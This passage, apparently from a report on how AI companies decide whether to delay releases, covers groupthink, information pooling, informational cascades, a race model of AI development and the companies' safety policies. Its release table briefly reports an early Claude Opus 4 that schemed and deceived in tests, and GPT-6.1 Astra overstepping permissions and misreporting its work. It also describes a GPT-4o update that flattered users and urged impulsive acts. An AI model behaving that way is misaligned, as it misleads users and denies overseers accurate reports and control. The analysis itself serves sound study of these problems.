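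Aldag and Fuller object that some of these results are true almost by definition. If a leader prevents open discussion of alternatives, the group will obviously discuss few of them. The objection is fair for counts of options but has less force for members' private disagreement, which a leader's style doesn't guarantee.

Janis's view that groups do worse without methodical procedures also has some support. Three of the four laboratory studies that tested it found at least one effect in the expected direction. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking and found most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms. They attributed the absence of symptoms mainly to the jury's methodical procedure.

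Studies of historical decisions support the same conclusion. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues coded accounts of ten government decisions and found that faults in how the group was organised and led strongly predicted how much its members sought agreement, while closeness predicted it only weakly. McCauley had earlier found that close groups had made all eight decisions he examined, including two that Janis admired, so closeness could not explain why some went wrong.

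Nobody has tested the whole model. Each experiment covered only some of the conditions and some of the consequences. The experiments that Aldag and Fuller reviewed used only students, who made imaginary or simulated decisions without the history and office politics of a real management team. The symptoms are also hard to measure. One questionnaire had separate questions for each of the eight symptoms, but the answers fell into only four groups. For another, Esser reports reliability scores between 0.02 and 0.46 for the individual symptoms, where 1 would mean that the questions about a symptom measured it consistently. Poor measurement could hide a real effect, but it also leaves defenders of the model with little evidence.

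The case studies have a different weakness, because researchers mostly chose decisions that had failed and then looked for groupthink in them. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that when people know a group failed, they infer that it worked badly, which is close to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. Herek, Janis and Huth avoided part of this problem by studying 19 international crises with varied outcomes, and found that decisions with more of the seven defects tended to turn out worse. That supports the link between the defects and bad outcomes, but it doesn't show that wanting to agree caused the defects, because a group can ignore alternatives for many other reasons.

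The two reviews describe a similar record, but Aldag and Fuller see little support for the full model and want a broader one, whereas Esser thinks it is too early to judge. Aldag later compared groupthink, in *The Psychologist*, to the chupacabra, a monster of recent folklore blamed for both dead livestock and failed crops. On this evidence, someone who runs release reviews has more reason to worry about the order in which people speak than about whether the team are friends.

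### Was the Challenger meeting groupthink?

The argument on the eve of the Challenger launch became a standard example of groupthink because it seems to show several of the symptoms. NASA had never lost a crew in flight, which could have made its managers overconfident. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* adds that the engineers who gave the warning worked for an outside firm, which left them open to stereotyping. Jerald Mason's request that Robert Lund put on his management hat looks like pressure on a dissenter, and the silence when a NASA manager asked for objections looks like self-censorship.

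Moorhead, Ference and Neck argued in 1991 that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger was a case of groupthink. Using the Rogers Commission's report, they found three of the conditions that Janis said lead to groupthink (closeness, isolation and a leader promoting an answer), all eight of its symptoms and five of the seven defects in decision-making that he linked to it. They also suggested giving time pressure a larger place in his model.

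Esser used the same report in 1995 and also concluded that groupthink had occurred, but he found only five of the symptoms. He saw no sign that the managers felt invulnerable, assumed they were morally right or stereotyped outsiders. He did find all seven defects, though. The two analyses therefore disagreed about three symptoms and two defects, which suggests that the results depend a lot on who does the coding.

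Esser and Lindoerfer had tried to be more systematic in 1989. They picked out 88 statements in the commission's report that bore on the groupthink model, and twice as many pointed towards groupthink as away from it. The proportion pointing towards it rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller criticise this analysis because none of the statements dealt with how close-knit the group was, and there was no successful launch decision for comparison. Agreement also grows in any group that is about to decide.

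Vaughan's account gives further reason to doubt Janis's model, although she was trying to explain the launch, not test the model. She reconstructed the evening from interviews with all 34 participants and describes the discussion as "heated and adversarial". A group that put harmony first would hardly have argued like that. In her view, both sides were following the rules and habits of their profession, in which cost and schedule always count and people respect the hierarchy. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, "but, you know, really I'm not of that grade structure".

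She also found that, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. The supporters' reasons were therefore less likely to appear in the report that the groupthink studies relied on.

The participants probably did not form a single close group. They worked at three sites for two organisations, and people at one site did not know what had happened at the others until they read Vaughan's draft. The four Thiokol managers who conferred among themselves are a better candidate, because they were few and the most senior of them pressed for a decision. But they also had a customer to satisfy and a burden of proof they could not meet, and either might have changed their minds even if they had no wish for harmony.

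The engineers' silence at the end of the call is easier to explain. McCauley distinguishes compliance, in which people agree in public but not in private, from a real change of mind. Boisjoly clearly had not changed his mind, and he later objected that Vaughan's account made the engineers "sound like puppets". But his managers had announced their decision before anyone asked for objections. A chair who wants to hear doubts should ask for them before the senior people speak.

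### Facts that only one person knows

An objection can fail even in a polite meeting with no domineering leader. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

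In some groups, every student read all the facts. In others, Stasser and Titus divided some of the facts among the four members. In one version, each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Together, the four students still had all the facts. The instructions warned them that other members might know things they didn't.

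| | Groups | Chose candidate A |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 18 | 83% |
| Members had different facts | 38 | 18% |

Discussion strengthened the students' initial preferences instead of filling the gaps in their information. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred him before the meeting and 75% afterwards. After the discussion, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known, but hardly any more of his bad ones.

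Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in a second version they split the initial support between B and C. These groups were no better at discovering A. All seven groups with divided facts that chose A had at least two members who preferred him from the start. No lone supporter persuaded a group to choose him, though seven groups is a small number.

They explain the result partly by chance. The more people who know a fact, the more likely one of them is to remember and mention it. Suppose four managers at a release review all know the same three reasons to launch, and each also knows of one fault the others don't. If all seven points are equally important, the group has a stronger case against launching, with four points against and three in favour, but each manager knows of three in favour and only one against.

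Now suppose each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any point they know. A fault known to one person then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a reason known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). On average, the managers mention about 2.3 of the three reasons to launch and only 1.2 of the four faults. This imbalance arises even if nobody hides anything or defers to anyone. In practice it may be worse, because people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

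The experiment has limits. Its candidates were imaginary, nothing depended on the choice, and "best" meant only that A had more good points. A serious security flaw would be harder to forget than a candidate's view on dormitory visiting hours. But the same tendency has appeared in other tasks. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about what everyone knew. The amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions, but the amount of shared information did not.

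### Bad news that staff withhold or managers dismiss

The students had no reason to hide a candidate's good points, but people on a failing project often have a reason to hide bad news, since it may reflect badly on them or their boss. Some of the best-known research on this concerns software projects, much of it by Mark Keil, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues.

Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed software project managers in 2007 about the status reports they wrote for their superiors. By their own estimates, the managers biased 60% of the reports, making about 40% look too good and 20% look too bad. These estimates rely on memory and were not checked against the real state of the projects, and managers may understate the bias because it reflects badly on them. Even so, an executive who reads ten favourable reports should expect some of the projects to be in worse shape than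 they appear.

In experiments published in 2003, Tan, Keil and colleagues asked students in the United States and Singapore to imagine working on a troubled software project. The students were more willing to report the trouble when the organisation welcomed bad news and when they would have found it difficult to hide. However, they were only saying what they would do, and they had no jobs to lose. The second result suggests that companies could try letting reviewers see the raw test results, so that staff gain less by softening the summary.

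Keil and colleagues have also studied the "deaf effect", in which a manager fails to act on a warning that someone has plainly delivered. In their laboratory studies, people paid more attention to a warning when the person reporting it was credible and when giving warnings was part of that person's job. This is partly sensible, since a trained auditor's doubts are usually worth more than a stranger's, but it becomes a problem when the person best placed to see a fault is a junior tester or a contractor.

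Withheld objections need a different remedy from dismissed ones. An anonymous reporting line may encourage a frightened tester to come forward, but it can make the warning easier to dismiss because the reader can't judge the sender. A company could reduce this problem by having a known safety reviewer check each anonymous report and present it under their own name.

A company could find out where warnings get lost by collecting every serious concern that staff wrote down before its last ten releases and counting how many reached the paper that the decision-makers read. If most did not, the problem is in reporting or summarising. If they did but the minutes record no discussion of them, the problem is in the meeting. This check will miss concerns that nobody wrote down.

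### Remedies for a release review

Asking people to prepare in writing before they talk takes little effort and has some evidence behind it, but it is not enough on its own. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* cites a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, which found that people who tried to recall relevant information before a meeting were more likely to mention facts that only they knew. However, the students in Stasser and Titus's study also wrote down everything they remembered, along with their own preferences, before the discussion, and most groups still chose the wrong candidate.

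If Stasser and Titus had counted the private preferences in the version that favoured B, only 25% would have been for A. A company that asks each reviewer for a yes or no before the meeting may collect the same error from everyone. It would probably do better to ask each reviewer what they know that could be a reason to wait, then show everyone all the answers before discussion starts. Nobody would then have to remember a fault and find a moment to raise it. This reasoning follows from the experiment, which didn't test the procedure itself.

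Another approach is to give each option an advocate. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using this procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. Winquist and Larson's results suggest that the extra time is useful only to the extent that it brings out facts most of the group didn't know.

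A devil's advocate is someone the group assigns to argue against the favoured option. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Schwenk found that using one led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared assigned advocates with a person who sincerely held the minority view. Groups that faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups that faced any of the three versions of devil's advocate tested. People may feel they have dealt with an objection once someone has argued it as an assigned role. The researchers measured the ideas people produced, not whether a later decision turned out to be right.

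A company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can invite people who already do. A release review could include the tester who rated the risk highest and a colleague who shares the concern. The colleague may matter, because lone supporters in Stasser and Titus's study failed to persuade their groups. The assigned advocate is still useful when nobody has doubts, or when those who do are unwilling to speak.

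Holding people accountable for a decision has also helped in some experiments. In a 1991 study by Kroon and colleagues, students playing prison administrators dealt with the aftermath of a riot. Groups that expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. They also made better decisions, although only one person judged the quality. In a similar 1992 experiment, Kroon and colleagues saw comparable effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

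Accountability can become a threat, which may have the opposite effect. Turner and colleagues told some groups that if they did badly, the experimenters would show a video of them to training classes. Close-knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, but groups with a ready excuse for failure did better. A company might therefore ask reviewers to explain their reasoning without threatening to punish anyone who turns out to be wrong.

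In a premortem, a team imagines that the release has already failed, and each member writes down why. The evidence for the exercise is weaker than its popularity suggests. The psychologist Gary Klein promoted it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. He wrote that a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington had found that people are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes when they imagine the event has already happened.

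Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain imagined events, varying whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations with more concrete incidents. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past. Nobody checked the explanations against what later happened, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra reasons included the one that mattered or whether people became better at forecasting.

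In a more direct test in 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its pros and cons or only its cons. This is useful if a team is overconfident. But the experiment did not show whether confidence falls further for bad plans than for good ones. If it falls equally for every release, a premortem does not help a company choose which to delay.

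A premortem may still be worth an hour because it makes criticism part of everyone's task. A tester who expects trouble can describe it without appearing disloyal. If each person writes alone first and the chair reads out every answer, the group also hears facts that only one person knew. A team could check whether premortems help by saving the answers and comparing them with the faults that appear after release.

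### Staff dissent at AI companies

At AI companies, contracts that discouraged former staff from speaking drew public attention first. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would release former staff from these terms.

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way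 to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns.

Some of these requests have since become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. The larger developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its rules.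 The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

The Californian protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a danger may fall outside it. Unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act itself, the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. A fault that does a little harm to millions of users would not normally qualify. The quarterly report to directors may also come too late for a launch two weeks away.

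A reporting channel mainly helps staff who are afraid to speak. It does less to stop managers from dismissing warnings they hear, although the duty to report to directors makes it harder to claim that nobody at the top knew. Neither law requires a company to delay a release because an employee has objected.

Public complaints can be good evidence about working conditions, such as a contract that penalised criticism or a deadline that left testers short of time, but they are weaker evidence about any one release. The 2024 letter was about the right to speak and did not show that a particular model had been released despite a specific warning. Anonymous testers' doubts about GPT-4o are more relevant to a single release, but they were about rushed tests rather than a known danger.

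The old contracts also make silence hard to interpret. If former staff stood to lose money by criticising their employer, outsiders could learn little from how few did. Only records from before a launch could show whether the decision-makers received an objection and how they answered it, and their answer might have been a good one.

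## How competitors' releases affect the decision

A company may take its own staff's warnings seriously and still go ahead because a rival has launched first. The rival's release can change the decision in two ways that look alike from outside the company: managers may take it as evidence that such a product is safe (social proof), or they may expect to lose customers if they wait (competition).

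Under the delay rule, a rival's release can lower the value of a delay or raise its cost. The hypothetical company estimated a 5% chance that its product's possible fault was real, so a month's delay was worth $12m and cost $8m. If a rival's release of a similar product reassures the managers and they lower their estimate to 3%, the delay is worth only $7.2m, so they release. If they keep their estimate but expect to lose $5m in sales to the rival during the month, the delay costs $13m, and they also release.

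If the managers saw the rival's test results, they might estimate the risk more accurately, but the company would still lose sales by delaying. Those sales matter less to the public than to the company, because customers who switch to the rival still get a product. A regulator weighing the delay would therefore leave most of the $5m out of its cost.

### How two releases can outweigh a failed test

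Each company can have good reason to copy a rival, and the whole industry can still end up making the wrong decision. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described how this happens when people decide one after another and can see what others did but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy the earlier decisions, whatever their own information suggests.

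Suppose several companies must each decide whether to release the same kind of product. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Before any tests, release and delay are equally likely to be correct. The first company's test finds no problem, so it releases, and the second company does the same. The third company's test gives a warning.

The third company can infer that both earlier tests found no problem. It then compares two explanations for what it knows:

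- If release is safe, two tests were right and one was wrong, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27.
- If release is unsafe, two tests were wrong and one was right, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

The first is twice as likely as the second, so the release has a two in three chance of being safe. The third company releases despite its own warning.

The third company would also have released if its test had found no problem, so its choice gives the fourth company no new information. If the fourth company's test also gives a warning, the company makes the same calculation and releases too, as does every company after it. After ten releases, the industry looks unanimous, even if the last eight tests all gave warnings. In that case, anyone who could see all ten results would put the chance that release is safe at 1 in 65.

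The two-in-three figure assumes that the second company would have followed its own test if the result had conflicted with the first company's release. The evidence would then be evenly balanced, and Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that the company would toss a coin. This makes the second release weaker evidence, because the company might have received a warning and released on the coin toss. The third company's figure drops to five in nine, which still favours release.

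With tests this accurate and the coin-toss rule, a cascade has begun by the second decision 78% of the time. The industry eventually settles on the right choice 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% a single company would achieve by trusting its own test. If nine companies shared their results and followed the majority, they would be right 86% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. If the third company published its warning, a fourth company whose test also warned would count two results on each side and judge the odds to be even. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a world in which people see only earlier actions with one in which they see the information behind them. In the second, a long enough run of contrary results changes what people do. A company therefore helps later ones more by publishing its test results than by only announcing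 a launch.

The model assumes that the right answer is the same for every company. That may be roughly true of a general danger, such as whether criminals will use any capable AI model to write malware. The assumption fails when the fault is specific to one AI model, for example because of an error in its training data. Rivals did not test that AI model, so their results are not evidence about it. A company whose own test gives a warning should then put the chance that release is safe at one in three. If it also counts its rivals' launches as evidence, it will wrongly double that figure to two in three.

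A rival's launch is also poor evidence of safety if the rival would have gone ahead whatever its test showed, which becomes more likely as competition increases. The crews who followed other aircraft into storms near Dallas had better evidence, because they could hear whether those ahead had got through. Similarly, six months of public use without harm is better evidence than the launch itself, although it reveals little about the risk of rare disasters.

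### Cascades in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt gave students almost the same problem as the companies in the example. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each student in turn privately saw one ball from that urn, heard the earlier students' guesses and then guessed which urn had been picked, earning money for a correct answer. A student who relied only on their own ball would be right two times in three.

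Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some were on the wrong urn. This supports the idea that people ignore their own information when others seem to agree, though they did not all follow the pattern in the other 15 rounds.

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with one another, and again observed substantial cascades. The added version may be closer to working life than the original. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers copy others to protect their reputation for ability. An executive whose product fails alongside everyone else's may get less blame than one whose product fails alone. That gives executives a reason to follow rivals even if they learn nothing about safety from them and would lose no sales by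 waiting.

The students in the experiments knew how reliable a clue each ball was and that everyone had drawn from the same urn. Executives don't know how good a rival's tests were or whether its product has the same faults as their own. The experiments therefore show that people can fall into cascades, but they don't measure how often AI companies do.

Companies' reactions to a flaw in a rival's product could help show whether social proof or competition was driving their own launches. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity is fragile when people are inferring what is best from others' choices, but sturdy when they gain directly from doing what others do. If a rival's product turned out to have a serious flaw and other companies paused similar launches, that would suggest they had been relying on social proof. If they carried on, competition would be the more likely reason,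 unless they had checked that their own products did not share the flaw.

### A race in which precautions cost time

Competition can push companies to take risks even when they all read the evidence correctly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first AI. They assume this AI will be so powerful that only the winner matters.

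Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's level of precautions is s, the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 − s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

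In one example, two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and each team values the other's safe win at half of its own, so e is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own level of precaution to just under 0.8. This gives the second team an almost 80% chance of a safe win, worth nearly 0.8, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5. The second team therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

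The teams stop cutting precautions when the second team no longer benefits from overtaking the leader. This happens when s − 0.2 = 0.5 × s, so the leader ends up with precautions of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's level of precautions is its advantage divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
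|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other.

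Suppose the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and e is still 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both do best to take full precautions, because each would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages about 42%. With four teams that don't know any of the capabilities, the chance is 50%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts about real companies.

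This is compatible in principle with the cascade model's advice to publish test results, because the two models concern different information. Sharing evidence of a common danger helps everyone judge whether release is safe, whereas revealing how far ahead or behind a team is can encourage corner-cutting. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. If a developer publishes a test of whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, rivals learn about the danger but also about how capable the model is.

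The race model leaves out much of what happens in ordinary product releases. Several AI companies sell competing products, so coming second does not mean losing everything. Customers may avoid an unreliable product, which gives companies a commercial reason to test it. In the model, there is no regulator, teams cannot make agreements, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The model is more relevant to a race for one decisive system than to a launch that brings a few months' extra sales. Even in ordinary competition, though, it explains why a company might test less when a rival is close behind.

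### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A rival's release can also change H, the harm that a delay would avoid. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, withholding or restricting a second model may prevent little harm. Two leading AI companies have provisions about competitors in their safety policies, and both give reasons beyond lost sales.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harms, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, the version of 15 April 2025 allows it to lower the safeguards it requires for that type of danger. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must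 announce the change publicly. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to support that claim. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's reasoning is sound if the two models are substitutes for anyone who wants to misuse them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. If everyone OpenAI refuses goes to the rival, OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent less harm than they seem to. But if OpenAI lowered its figure to 55%, its model would let through nine times as many dangerous requests, some of them from people who would never have tried the rival's. OpenAI would still be more protective than the rival, so the only remaining check on lowering its safeguards would be its own judgment about overall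 risk.

The change drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, among the framework's critics. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach. That complaint makes the competitor clause more worrying, since a company can more easily adjust a vague standard. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the framework, although the board can reverse it.

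In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The earlier policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require and, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause development. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, but an appendix lists three situations in which it accepts obligations because of what its competitors are doing.

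| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
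| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although in the race model teams have the most reason to cut precautions when the race is close. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026), but neither statement commits it to pausing. It also lists safeguards that it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do.

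Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

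The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake. Defenders also point out that the old policy had always allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar promises. Critics answer that most readers took the policy as an unconditional promise because the company had written it as one.

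One company's pause may achieve little if others carry on. But every company can make the same argument, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that its own place at the front makes the world safer. The revision also resembles the valve experiments, in which some executives ignored stopping rules they had written themselves.

The two policies also treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has acted carelessly before it can relax its safeguards, so the safeguards stay when it is unsure. Anthropic's obligations to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. This difference matters because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models.

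### When companies copy restraint

Competition can also favour caution, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171. The signatories included Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

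The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI research if that became necessary. They did not ask their own companies to stop, and they argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a cascade, people can see what others do but not what they think. A public list of signatures reveals some private doubts, although people may also sign because their colleagues have.

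On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours.

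The executives could not have learned much about the danger from one another in nine hours. More likely, they found it easier to support a slowdown once their competitors did, just as companies find it harder to delay a release when competitors go ahead with theirs. They may also have wanted to avoid looking reckless. Endorsing a slower pace requires very little of them, so their quick agreement is weak evidence that any of them would give up a launch.

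Amodei describes a similar process over a longer period, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to please Anthropic and so mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The account is also Amodei's own, and would be more convincing if the other companies confirmed why they had changed.

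The first large postponement under this new approach came at the end of November. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards before it began, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. He said the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

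The delay is better evidence of restraint than an endorsement would be, because delays cost money and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only eleven days before announcing this one. But six weeks is short, and smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. The delay is also somewhat at odds with the argument that one company cannot sensibly slow down alone, though it is much less costly than an open-ended pause.

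Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours, as Altman had in September. They proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence, which is different from postponing a training run. Reuters reported that OpenAI had already shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because of its internal tests, not to match a rival. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants federal law to require precautions from every company. Such a law would put every company at less of a disadvantage if it waited, though it might also suit large companies that can afford to comply.

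Others rejected the case for slowing down. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Mowshowitz, by contrast, objected that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so a race to match them would still leave the industry in danger.

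A common objection to American companies slowing down is that Chinese companies would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. They learn partly through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They also benefit from methods that American companies have already shown to work.

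If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink that lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates of untested policies, and a delayed release would not stop spies from stealing a model or researchers from sharing ideas. Still, the estimates suggest that a company may overestimate how much it would lose by waiting if it assumes its rivals would progress just as quickly without its releases to learn from.

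## AI releases that went ahead and AI releases that were held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models while rivals were releasing theirs. OpenAI has also released an update despite doubts from some of its own testers. Comparing these decisions gives some idea of which warnings stop a release, although there are few cases and most of the information comes from the two companies.

| Release | Planned date | Warning and who raised it | Kind of evidence | Decision | Outcome |
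|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Days away | Might help people make biological weapons; safety staff | Controlled trial | Delayed ten days | More tests did not confirm the fear |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, April 2025) | None announced | Behaviour felt slightly off; expert testers | Impressions | Released | Rolled back within days |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, spring 2025) | None known | Schemed and deceived; Apollo Research | Tests in invented situations | Trained further | Later version launched in May |
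| Open-weight model (OpenAI, July 2025) | That week | Risky areas not fully checked; OpenAI's leaders | No bad result disclosed | Delayed | Released in August |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, April 2026) | None known | Could find unknown software flaws; Anthropic | Test results | Withheld from the public | Held back until June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | None known | Dangerous hacking ability; OpenAI | Company's own assessment | Restricted | Public version refuses advanced hacking requests |
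| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | October | Overstepped its permissions and misreported its work; OpenAI's researchers | Test results | Dropped | Harm avoided, if any, unknown |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after the rushed launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this had happened.

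During training, OpenAI has a model write answers and scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like the answer. The model gradually learns to write answers that score well. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

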